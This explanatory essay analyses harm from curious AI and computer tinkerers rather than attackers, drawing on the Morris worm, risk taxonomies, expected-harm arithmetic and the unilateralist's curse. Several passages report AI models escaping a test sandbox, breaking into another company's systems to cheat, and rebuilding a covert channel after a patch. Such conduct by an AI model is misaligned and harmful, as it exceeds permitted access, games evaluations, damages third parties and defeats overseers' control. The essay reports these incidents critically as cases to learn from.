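# Curious tinkerers rather than attackers as a source of AI harm

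## Who counts as a tinkerer, and how harm happens without malice

In November 1988 Robert T. Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the Internet to prove that such a program could travel there. A design flaw made it copy itself faster than he had expected, and it bogged down thousands of computers, as eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001) recounts.

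Morris was a tinkerer, meaning someone who experiments with a tool out of curiosity, for fun or to learn, without aiming to harm anyone. An attacker uses a tool to harm, steal, coerce or spy. These definitions depend on the person's aim rather than the damage, since an attacker can fail and a tinkerer can bring down a network. Many people who cause harm are neither. For example, a clerk who mistypes an instruction to a piece of software is neither experimenting nor trying to cause harm.

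### Motive, skill, permission and care

Words like "hacker" and "amateur" combine four facts about a person that vary separately. Motive is what the person wants to happen. Skill is how well they handle the tool. Permission is whether the owner of a system, or the law governing a shared space, allows what they are doing. Care is the effort they put into foreseeing harm and into containment, which means keeping an experiment from affecting systems and people outside it. Someone who lacks care can be reckless, taking a risk they know about, or negligent, failing to notice a risk they should have noticed.

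People who use AI maliciously can lack technical skill, although we tend to picture them as skilled and harmless users as bumbling. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, many tools for faking voices and images are free or cheap and require no technical expertise, and scammers use cloned voices to trick people into transferring money.

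Highly skilled people can also cause harm without malice. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models in one of its own cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a timeline that includes an earlier warning. Weeks before, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI found out after this caused an outage, patched the immediate holes and resumed training. Paid staff testing their own product are a borderline case of tinkerers, but they were running an experiment to learn something and had as much skill as anyone in the field. They took too little care, but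 nothing in the account suggests that they wished Hugging Face any harm.

Whether someone has permission is also separate from their motive. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers of the riskiest models to consider restricting and monitoring even their own employees' access, because an insider with permission to use the models might have a bad motive and misuse them. A hobbyist who sends up a drone to look at a wildfire means no harm but doesn't have permission. Good-faith research means testing a system for flaws so they can be fixed, while taking care to avoid harm. The term refers to the researcher's motive and care, so the research can be done with or without the owner's permission.

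### Drone pilots and worm authors

*Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026), an article for the US Forest Service, sorts the intentions of people who fly drones near wildfires into "criminal, careless or clueless". Flying in that restricted airspace is a federal crime whatever the pilot intends, so "criminal" presumably refers to a criminal purpose. The other two categories concern care, and none of the three depends on the pilot's skill.

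The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2021), draws a similar line in its guidance on drones near airports. It separates people unaware of the problems they may create from those who mean to disrupt, such as activists, and, at the extreme, criminals and terrorists. DroneXL's *EASA publishes guidelines for handling drone incidents at airports* (2021), a trade-press account of the guidance, adds an intermediate case, the pilot who deliberately ignores a no-fly zone. That is recklessness, a more serious fault than the negligence an unaware pilot might be guilty of.

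Computer scientists recognized curiosity as a motive earlier. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) classifies worms, programs that copy themselves across a network, partly by how they work and partly by who writes them and why. The first of its eight motives is "Experimental Curiosity". The others are pride and power, commercial advantage, extortion and criminal gain, two kinds of protest, terrorism and cyber warfare. Under curiosity, the paper notes "a continual tendency" of individuals to experiment with viruses and worms, and describes the Morris worm as "an experiment which escaped". Its other example, the ILOVEYOU email worm of 2000, is weaker. A student designed it and proposed it as a thesis project before its release, but that doesn't show why anyone released it.

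The next motive on the list, pride and power, covers people who want to show off their knowledge and their ability to hurt others, and who attack any vulnerable system they find. In practice, it overlaps with curiosity. Keith Bostic, who fought the Morris worm at Berkeley, told eWeek that most worm authors had no malicious intent and were mostly kids having fun and showing off. That is one responder's impression, unsupported by any count, and the showing off would put some of those kids in the pride and power group.

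Security teams encounter harm without malice when they log incidents, and the vocabularies they use classify it differently. Intel's *Threat Agent Motivations* (2015) lists "Accidental" among its ten motives, and Intel explains that a motive need not be hostile. STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about threats, adopted this idea. Its vocabulary, reproduced in *Attack motivation*, has an entry for the non-hostile actor who causes harm inadvertently. VERIS, a vocabulary for recording incidents, lists "fun, curiosity, or pride" as one motive but gives unintentional actions the label "not applicable", as Patrick Maroney quoted it on a standards mailing list.

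Morris fits both VERIS entries. He released the program on purpose, out of curiosity, but did not intend the harm it caused. A form with a single field for intent cannot record both facts.

### Hard cases

Pranks are hard to classify because a prankster does want something to happen to somebody. Schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps to make and share fake pornographic pictures of classmates, mostly girls, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as abuse. On the definitions above, a pupil who does this is an attacker, however young and unskilled. The pupil may well call it a joke, but the joke works only by humiliating the classmate, so harm is the aim. Someone whose prank went wrong counts as a tinkerer if they honestly expected the victim to laugh.

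Trespass for fun means getting into somebody else's system without permission, out of curiosity. The intruder counts as a tinkerer as long as they only look around, though reading private correspondence comes close to spying. The owner sees only that someone got in and usually can't tell a curious visitor from a thief, so they have to investigate as if it were a thief.

A person who carries on after being told to stop has the same motive as before but now knows the risk, so what might have been negligence becomes recklessness. On the timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI was in roughly this position when it resumed training, although its warning came from an outage rather than an official. Such a person does not become an attacker at any clear point, but the longer they continue while the damage is visible, the less reason others have to believe they do not want it.

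### Four routes from experiment to harm

An experiment can spread by itself, as a worm does, without carrying anything destructive. According to Weaver and colleagues, worms most commonly had either no payload, meaning no code beyond what they needed to copy themselves, or one that did not work. Such worms could still have a significant effect through the traffic they generated and the load they put on machines. Once a program like this is spreading, its author's good intentions no longer affect what it does.

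An experiment can also affect strangers' systems or a space that other people share. In these cases, much of the harm may come from the precautions other people take. When someone sights an unauthorized drone over a wildfire, Avitt explains, the fire manager must close the airspace to every aircraft supporting the firefighting, including medical flights. This happens even if the drone hits nothing, and its pilot may never learn that the air tankers stopped flying.

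Some experiments cause harm because they keep running while nobody watches. This can easily happen by accident with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running code or sending messages over many steps with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that because agents act autonomously, people find it harder to intervene before a failure causes harm. Someone who starts an agent and goes to bed leaves all later decisions to it. In the OpenAI case, the agents recreated their communication channel within days of the patch and later used it in the break-in at Hugging Face, so an experiment without enough supervision also reached another company's systems.

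On the remaining route, the experiment itself may hurt nobody, but the tinkerer publishes the result and someone else misuses it. An attacker made the Slapper worm by taking the source code of an earlier worm, Scalper, and adding a new way in, regardless of what Scalper's author had wanted. Weaver and colleagues concluded that, with reusable code in circulation, an attacker could release a worm almost as soon as a software flaw became public. Publication is also hard to undo. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run or alter it outside the developer's control, and nobody can recall it after release. A hobbyist who strips the safeguards from such a model and posts the result for fun makes it available to everyone, including attackers. The tinkerer's share of the blame is most open to argument on this route, because the harm requires an attacker.

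### Neither misuse nor malfunction

Most schemes for classifying AI risks have one category for people who mean harm and another for systems that go wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the usual choice as "an accident or an act of misuse".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI risks into three categories: misuse, where actors "deliberately use AI systems to cause harm"; malfunctions, where systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways; and systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society. Suppose a curious student tells an agent to explore a network, and the agent's probing knocks out a clinic's booking system. This is not misuse, because the student meant no harm, and it is not a systemic risk, because it came from one person's use of an agent. Malfunction is also a poor fit, because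 that category concerns how the system behaves, and here the agent did as it was asked and the fault lay mainly with the student. The case could still be classed as a malfunction because the outcome was unexpected, and the *Report* says its categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

Other schemes make a similar distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "misuse" only for cases where people intend harm, but acknowledges that many real risks are hard to categorize clearly. *Astra* (2026) assigns responsibility to the end user when harm results from intentional human action, and to the AI system when the design is at fault.

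American guidance explicitly leaves out the student. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote the guidelines, NIST AI 800-1, for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The second public draft, from January 2025, defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. A footnote excludes accidental harms to public safety.

MIT's *AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to covering the student. It collects risks named in earlier frameworks, and the March 2026 version contains 1,725 of them from 74 documents. It classifies risks by cause and by subject. The causal categories cover whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether they did so intentionally, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The student fits under human, unintentional and after deployment, but again no subject category fits the student well.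 The domains include "Malicious actors & misuse" and "AI system safety, failures & limitations", and the closest match is a subdomain for overreliance and unsafe use, which deals mainly with people who trust or depend on AI too much.

Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional when it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so even a reckless tinkerer who expects damage without wanting it would be grouped with the attackers. They classify 35% of the risks as intentional, 35% as unintentional, and the rest as unclear. These are shares of entries in other people's lists, so they don't measure how much harm each kind of risk causes.

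One good reason for this division is that adversaries look for ways around a safeguard and careless people don't, so a defence against adversaries has to withstand that search. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies an adversarial user as the driver of misuse and an adversarial AI as the driver of misalignment. It puts harm that an AI causes without realizing it in a separate category, mistakes. DeepMind expects severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely and easier to reduce with ordinary safety practices, and it concentrates its strategy on the two adversaries. The student's accident would probably count as a mistake, although the definition is based on what the AI failed to realize and doesn't account for what the student overlooked.

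Methods for estimating risk can have the same gap. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes asking whether an AI system could serve a particular malicious use, how well it would do so, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. This suits the paper's subject, bad actors, but the investigator has to name a malicious use before starting, so the method can miss accidents like the one at the clinic, which nobody intended.

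A few schemes for classifying harm do make room for tinkerers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness and safety called the Columbia Convening, counts cases where users unknowingly misuse a system or take it outside its intended scope as unintentional harms. It treats the user's ability as a separate factor. The unintentional category leaves out reckless users, who know what they are risking. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) has a category called "Adversarial Attacks" for misuse with "malicious or benign purposes" that the designers did not intend. Despite its name, the category would include someone who, for fun, writes a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

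Whether people classify a case as intentional or unintentional affects which safeguards they choose. For intentional risks, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends measures such as checking customers' identities and detecting malicious use. For unintentional risks, it recommends better accountability and analysis of what caused a failure. A curious student with a clean record would pass the identity check, and the failure analysis would begin after the clinic had lost its bookings.

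## Three views of how much tinkerers matter

The student whose agent knocks out a clinic's bookings is a single case. Whether tinkerers deserve much attention depends on how many there are and how much harm their accidents do, and writers on the subject disagree. Some think tinkerers are an underrated danger. Others answer that they are mostly harmless and often useful. A third group would set aside the question of intent, because the clinic loses the same bookings whatever the student meant to do.

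### Tinkerers as an underrated danger

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies the internet, uses the Morris worm to explain why AI agents worry him. In the podcast interview *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), he describes Morris as someone who started a program and forgot about it until its copies were everywhere. Morris was expert enough to become a professor at MIT, but his skill didn't prevent this.

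Zittrain expects agents to make this kind of harm easier to cause. A user only has to give an agent a broad goal, and it can keep running after the user loses interest. He compares abandoned agents to space junk, which collides with other junk and creates more of it, and which nobody is responsible for clearing up. He doesn't expect permission prompts to solve the problem, because a user who wants to see a cartoon hamster dance will agree to anything. His interviewer, Kevin Frazier, concluded that "well-intentioned or neglectful folks" can cause really bad outcomes with no bad actor involved, and Zittrain agreed.

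Neither of them ranks the careless above the malicious. In the same interview Zittrain worries about someone paying $500 for a bot that makes another person's life miserable online. Getting from "tinkerers can do harm" to "we underrate them" takes some arithmetic:

expected harm = people × attempts per person × chance of an accident × damage per accident

Expected harm is the average over many years. For attackers, the third term is the chance that an attack succeeds. All the numbers in this table are invented.

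| Group | People | Attempts each per year | Chance that an attempt does harm | Damage each time | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkerers | 1,000,000 | 20 | 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Attackers, ordinary targets | 100 | 10 | 1 in 20 | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Attackers, chosen targets | 100 | 10 | 1 in 20 | $2 million | $100 million |

Each of these tinkerers is almost harmless, but a million of them make 20 million attempts a year, which cause 200 accidents and $10 million of damage. The hundred attackers succeed 50 times a year. If each success causes $100,000 of damage, the attackers do half as much harm as the tinkerers in total, although the average attacker does 5,000 times as much as the average tinkerer.

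Only the damage changes in the last row. Attackers can pick the most damaging target and keep going once they are in, so suppose that each success costs $2 million. They would then do ten times as much harm as the tinkerers. Careless people far outnumber criminals, but the number of people is only one of the four terms.

Damage per accident is probably the hardest term to estimate from experience, because harm may be heavy-tailed, meaning a few events account for most of the total. Suppose one tinkerer's accident in 10,000 costs $5 billion and the rest cost $50,000 as before. The average accident then costs about $550,000, and the tinkerers' expected harm is about $110 million a year, slightly more than the attackers' in the last row. But with 200 accidents a year, a $5 billion accident happens only once in 50 years on average. Twenty years of records would probably contain no such accident,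 and anyone relying on them would then estimate the tinkerers' harm at $10 million a year.

If the danger is underrated, this is the most likely reason. But the same reasoning applies to any imaginable rare disaster, and attackers could also cause rare, extreme harm.

AI agents seem bound to increase the number of people who tinker and the number of attempts they make. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger launched the agent OpenClaw in early 2026, and people who were not computer experts quickly began to experiment with it, according to RealClearBooks' *AI's Blank Space* (2026). They had it answer email and manage files, and some let it change software settings and write and apply new code. One instruction to such an agent can set off dozens of actions, any of which might go wrong.

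Whether large numbers of weak actors matter also depends on how many obstacles they face. *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), a paper on deliberate biological attacks, models an actor who must complete a series of steps to cause an event. More powerful actors are more likely to complete each step, but weak ones are far more numerous. In the model, a powerful actor is the likely culprit behind an attack, but weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls.

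Another example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors for every strong one, and that a weak actor has a 10% chance of passing each step while a strong one has a 90% chance. If an event takes five steps, the weak actors together produce 0.1 events on average and the strong one produces 0.59. If it takes three, the weak actors produce 10 and the strong one 0.73.

This is only an analogy for accidents, but a hobbyist must also get several things working before an experiment can hurt anyone. The paper also finds that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main constraint. An AI tool that helps only with the easy steps should therefore change little, while one that helps with the hardest could change a great deal.

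The formula ignores interactions between experiments. Zittrain describes two Amazon sellers offering the same used book. One apparently used a rule that set the price 1% below the rival's, and the other used a rule that set it about 30% above. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they raised the price by roughly 29% a round, enough to take a $20 book past $2 million in 46 rounds. One copy had reached about $2.4 million when somebody noticed. That price hurt nobody, but agents whose owners have never heard of each other could get into similar spirals over things that matter more. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so such accidents could increase faster than the number of people causing them.

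### When the most optimistic person decides

The number of tinkerers matters in another way when a single act is enough to do the damage, because only one of them has to go ahead. In 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia, which had virtually no wild ones. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. The animals multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

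*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each wants to act only if it would do more good than harm. Nobody knows the action's true value, so each person estimates it with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, someone will still take it if even one person's error is large enough to make their estimate positive.

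Say that each of *n* people wrongly judges a harmful act safe with probability *p*. One person holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If their errors are independent, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that someone acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1%, the chance that someone goes ahead is about 10% for ten people, 63% for a hundred and 99% for five hundred. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, people judge less accurately. Their errors follow a bell curve, and the act's true value is one standard deviation below zero. Each person is then wrong about 16% of the time, and with four people the chance that someone goes ahead is about 50%.

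In this model, the highest estimate in the group determines what happens. As the group grows, that estimate rises further above the truth, even though the average estimate becomes more accurate and nobody is selfish or biased towards optimism.

Tinkerers fit the model imperfectly. They mostly want to see what will happen, and someone who never thinks about strangers' losses will judge more of the harmful acts to be fine, which raises *p*. But the curse applies only where one act does most of the damage. A hobbyist who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and posts the result fits well, because the tenth copy adds little harm beyond the first. Flying a drone near a fire fits less well, because each flight does its own harm and the ordinary expected-harm formula covers it.

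The 63% figure assumes that errors are independent, but hobbyists read the same forums and follow the same guides, so they may all be wrong together. In the extreme case, where a hundred people share a single judgment that has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that anyone acts falls to 1%, but if the judgment is wrong, all hundred act. The expected number of people who act is one in both cases. Shared errors therefore make an irreversible one-off like the rabbits less likely, but they don't change the expected total damage when every repetition causes fresh damage.

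People can also allow for the unilateralist's curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers 15 researchers who are each deciding whether to publish a risky paper. The paper is as likely to be good for the world as bad, and each researcher has a private impression of it that is right 75% of the time. If they all followed their own impressions, a harmful paper would get published about 99% of the time.

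A more careful researcher notices that her choice makes a difference only if the other 14 have stayed silent, in which case they probably saw something wrong with the paper. So she stays silent too. But if everyone reasons this way, she can't learn what the others think from their silence, and she may as well trust her own impression. The post's solution to this circular reasoning is for a researcher with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time, with a probability of about 15%. The chance that a harmful paper is published then falls to about 43%, but about 18% of good papers go unpublished. A majority vote among the 15 would bring both kinds of mistake below 2%.

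Bostrom and colleagues make a similar calculation, but doubt that real people can do this sort of reasoning, which usually requires at least a guess at how many others could act. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, cite evidence that people do not fully take into account how other people's actions depend on what those people know. The LessWrong post replies that firms bidding in US federal auctions have handled a closely related problem impressively well. This offers little reassurance about tinkerers, because a firm in an auction knows it has rivals, while a hobbyist at home may think nobody has had the idea before.

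Bostrom and colleagues would rather rely on norms. Under their "principle of conformity," people should hold back enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse, for example by deferring to existing laws or a vote.

Institutions often guard against the unilateralist's curse even when nobody in them has heard of it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. He argues that the researcher should pass it on, because drug development has many later stages that can catch dangers. Armstrong accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks it matters most for rare extreme risks, under-regulated areas and new technologies, where society has no such later stages. He thought future AI would fit all three categories.

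The curse applies to more than amateurs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence. In that paper, the developer that most fears a catastrophe has the strongest reason to go first, provided it trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's.

### Tinkerers as mostly harmless and often useful

People who defend tinkerers can point to many feared attacks that never happened. Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet (2013) collected several examples in *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology*, written for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. In 2008, a congressional commission had predicted that the United States would suffer a bioterrorist attack by 2013. *The Atlantic* had imagined anonymous hobbyists engineering a virus to kill the president in 2016. Grushkin and colleagues complained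 that such fears rested on speculation and that almost nobody had looked at what amateurs were doing. Their survey found that most amateurs were still learning the basics.

Todd Kuiken wrote in *DIYbio*, an article for *The Scientist*, that "much of this alarm is overblown". He thought critics overestimated what amateurs could do and underestimated their ethics. He described Genspace, a community laboratory in Brooklyn that had recruited outside experts to advise on safety and review projects before any regulator required it to.

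People also need skill to use a tool they have access to. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, stress tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pick up by practice and can't easily write down. Engineers build aeroplanes from standard parts, but that doesn't mean any member of the public can build one that flies. Similarly, even professional laboratories struggled to combine standard biological parts. One student in a bioengineering competition gave up on laboratory work after a few weeks because there wasn't time to learn the basics.

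These arguments answer fears about attackers better than fears about accidents. Most of the failed predictions concerned terrorists and assassins, so their failure is weak evidence of how often well-meaning amateurs have accidents. Lack of skill stops a beginner from making anything very dangerous, but it also makes ordinary mishaps more likely.

Grushkin and colleagues judged the risk of an accidental hazardous release to be low because so few amateurs were doing sophisticated work. They expected that to change and wanted the risk reassessed as it did. They also advised policymakers to look no more than five to seven years ahead, a period that ended by 2020.

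Others were less reassured. The Global Young Academy (2018) thought recent accidents counted against the amateurs. Filippa Lentzos, who had helped to write the 2014 paper on tacit knowledge, warned with two colleagues in CTC Sentinel (2022) of "accidental, reckless, or malicious misuse of biology" and of oversight that was falling behind. The 2014 paper had said explicitly that it was not denying the threat, so this isn't quite a change of mind. But it shows that someone can believe past alarms were exaggerated and still worry about accidents.

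The evidence that tinkerers are useful is more direct than the evidence for the separate claim that they are harmless. Amateurs designed a $600 kit for copying DNA when a professional machine cost more than $2,000. Players of the online game Foldit took three weeks to work out the shape of an enzyme that scientists had struggled with for a decade. The enzyme came from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys.

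Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle of conformity throughout history might not have worked well, because many advances came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than those who did damage. They add that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that they benefited from a push towards independence, which people today may not need.

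Armstrong makes a related point about business. Most new ventures fail, so a warning that "you are unlikely to succeed" is fair to each founder, yet society gains from having many people try. This argument works because a failed company mainly hurts its owners and backers, so it doesn't extend to experiments whose failures harm strangers.

The case for AI tinkerers rests largely on the need for outside testing. Shayne Longpre and colleagues make this case in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies' terms of use can forbid what an honest tester has to do, so some researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. The paper asks companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. Without outside tests, the public has to trust what developers say about their own models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that models had escaped their sandboxes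 (isolated test environments). In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens praised the companies for disclosing the escapes but said that outsiders couldn't fully verify the story.

Defenders of open-weight models extend the argument from testing a system to taking it apart. The proceedings of the Columbia Convening argue that openness allows independent scrutiny and lets people outside the developer build their own safeguards. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, adds that people who use a model on a provider's computers must trust the provider with their data. He thinks that open-weight models from trustworthy developers, alongside hosted ones, are critical for reducing the risk of malicious models. But he also warns that sophisticated users can get unconstrained behaviour from open models,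 which are already powerful enough for many harmful purposes.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. They may fall hardest on people who obey them, and Grushkin and colleagues report an argument that tighter oversight would increase the risk by driving amateurs to work in secret. The people around them could then no longer notice unsafe work and object. The public would also lose some cheap teaching, since a community laboratory charges $150 to $300 for 9 to 12 hours of laboratory classes. No one knows how many people would start working in secret, and the argument is weaker for restrictions that a hobbyist hardly notices.

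### Intent as the wrong question

Suppose two people connect the same agent to the same network with the same access and no containment, one to damage the network and the other to see what the agent will do. If the agent deletes a database, the owner loses the same records either way. On this view, the useful questions are what the agent can do, what it can reach, and what would stop it.

Rescorla comes close to this position from the perspective of computer security. Ordinary software mostly does what its programmers wrote, but AI models are unpredictable even to their designers, and a model that passed its tests may still misbehave. He reports that the best current practice is to assume the model *will* misbehave, even when nobody is attacking it, and to limit the damage it can do. Safeguards built on that assumption don't depend on knowing who the user is.

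Intent is also hard to judge from a user's behavior. Rescorla notes that the line between safety and security blurs when users ask for something they don't know the designers meant to forbid. Because models sometimes refuse innocent requests, people have good reason to ask again. When a developer sees in the logs that someone kept retrying a refused request, that user could be an attacker, a tinkerer, or a person who wants help with homework.

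*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) also attributes the risk to the system, arguing that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell says that security and privacy have not advanced enough to deal with "foreseeable negative outcomes".

The word "foreseeable" has a history in product safety. Zittrain notes that people use screwdrivers to open paint cans, and that a maker would want to know this because it may call for a safer alternative. A manufacturer who learns of such a habit can't simply point to the instructions. The European Union's 2006 rules on machinery already covered such misuse, defining it as use that falls outside what the instructions intended but may result from predictable human behaviour.

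The EU's AI Act adopted this idea. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition depends on whether the provider could have foreseen the behaviour, whatever the user's motive, and a bored student trying things out is easy to foresee. It would also cover a case like the two booksellers if their software were AI, because it includes interaction between systems.

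Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and design human oversight for both. High-risk systems are those used in areas such as hiring, education and essential services. A hobbyist's home-made agent usually won't qualify, so although the concept of foreseeable misuse fits tinkerers well, the Act's high-risk duties may not cover the tools they use.

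Misuse is also harder to foresee with AI than with screwdrivers, because a general-purpose agent has no single intended purpose and its users can add new tools to it at any time. Zittrain complains that nobody keeps an inventory of where people have embedded AI models or what they expected the models to do. A manufacturer can't study how customers misuse its product without knowing where they use it.

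Legal scholars also have practical reasons to look beyond intent. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists an AI agent's "state of mind" among the issues likely to cause problems for existing law. It also raises the question of how courts could use industry standards to judge negligence, which would let them consider what a careful developer or user would have done.

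Still, intent affects how much harm people do, even if it doesn't change the damage from a given accident. In the table of invented figures, an attacker's attempt was 5,000 times as likely to do harm as a tinkerer's, because the attacker was trying to do harm. Attackers also choose targets where they can do more damage, and they keep going when a curious person would have stopped in alarm. Ignoring intent therefore works well for deciding whether to put an agent in a sandbox, but poorly for predicting how many people will try to get out of one.

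### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts, including how bad accidents get. If a tinkerer's worst accident does a few thousand dollars of damage and takes someone in IT a weekend to fix, the defenders are right to complain about overreaction, and the learning may outweigh the harm from even a very large number of accidents. But if one accident in 10,000 is a catastrophe, the defenders could be right about almost every tinkerer they have met and still be wrong about the total harm.

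The accident rate is hard to estimate because people report damage but seldom report experiments that went well. Two hundred accidents would be a rate of one in 100,000 if there were 20 million attempts, but one in ten if there were only 2,000. Tinkerers also have little reason to report an accident that nobody traced to them, so the count of accidents is probably too low.

AI could change both. Agents add attempts, and they can take over steps that used to require skill. In the model of biological attacks, this loss of the skill barrier lets weak actors overtake strong ones. It would also weaken the argument from tacit knowledge wherever an AI model can supply the missing skill. But AI could also make accidents rarer if a model warns its user or declines to do something obviously dangerous, and we can't tell from the arithmetic which effect is larger.

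The remaining question is whether curious people respond to safeguards, especially to friction: small obstacles, such as warnings or delays, that a determined person can get past. If they do, intent matters after all when choosing safeguards, because a cheap warning could prevent most of the harm from tinkerers but hardly any from attackers. In the invented table, a warning that stopped nine in ten tinkerers would save $9 million a year.

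The unilateralist's curse supports a less optimistic view. If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of misjudging a harmful act as safe and doing it, a warning that stops 90 of them at random cuts the chance that someone acts from 63% to about 10%. But warnings don't stop people at random. Those who ignore them are likely to be the people who were already surest that nothing would go wrong. If they include the one person who would have acted, the warning prevents no harm, because the 90 people it stopped would not have done any.

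## Early computer worms: how much damage an experiment can do

Damage per accident is the hardest part of the expected-harm formula to estimate, but there are some real figures from computer worms. Once released, a worm spreads without further help from whoever wrote it, so one person's mistake can reach as far as the network and its software allow. The Morris worm of 1988 is the best documented. Congress's auditors studied it, a court heard evidence about it, Cornell ran an inquiry, and people who fought it recorded events hour by hour.

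### What Morris wanted and what went wrong

The Internet of 1988 was a research network that no one managed as a whole. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes it as more than 500 smaller networks connecting over 60,000 computers. Each university or agency looked after its own machines and often gave the job to a researcher who did it part-time.

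The clearest account of Morris's motive comes from *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit upheld his conviction. The court found that he wanted to show how poor network security was by exploiting flaws he had discovered. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computer time and escape notice. According to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018), a friend told *The New York Times* that the worm was a harmless experiment that had spread because of a programming error.

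Some of the people who cleaned up after Morris's worm were less sure of his intentions. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, a Purdue University technical report, Spafford (1989) was puzzled that so many people claimed to know what Morris had intended. The program contained no code meant to damage machines, though Morris could easily have added some. But it had no way of stopping its own spread, and it had features to help it avoid capture. Morris refused to speak to Cornell's commission, which had to speculate about his reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*.

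*A nice summary of the Cornell report* (Comer, 1989) relays the university newspaper's account of the commission's findings. The commission found no evidence that Morris wanted the worm to copy itself uncontrollably, but it accused him of "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences. That seems fair. He released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell, which suggests he knew he didn't have permission. He still looks more like a tinkerer than an attacker, because he had the access and skill to wreck those machines if he had wanted to.

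The design error was in how the worm handled machines it had already infected. Morris knew that several copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm, so he programmed the worm to check for an existing copy and normally move on if it found one. But an administrator could have protected a machine by making it falsely answer "yes" to this check, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway after one "yes" in seven. He relied on shutdowns, which typically happened every week or two, to remove the extra copies.

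This could have worked if the worm had checked each machine only rarely. If other copies check an infected machine once a day, it gains about one extra copy a week, which the next restart removes. If they check it 30 times an hour, it gains about four extra copies an hour, or about a hundred a day. Each extra copy uses processing time and looks for more machines, so the checks also become more frequent. Spafford records that one computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 infection attempts from Cornell machines in seven and a half hours, which is more than 30 an hour.

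Machines stopped because they were overloaded. Princeton's main computer crashed soon after midnight, and others ran out of room to start new programs. Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause. Morris had built a limit on the worm's growth, then weakened it so that nobody could use it to stop the worm. He miscalculated how weak the limit could safely be, but he would not have needed that calculation if he had been willing to let other people switch the worm off.

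### The night of the worm and the lost warning

Accounts of the worm's release time on November 2 range from 5 p.m. to about 8:30 p.m. The first reports came in at 9 p.m., according to GAO, and by early morning the worm had infected thousands of computers and disrupted most of the country's major research centers. It did not affect classified government systems or operational military systems.

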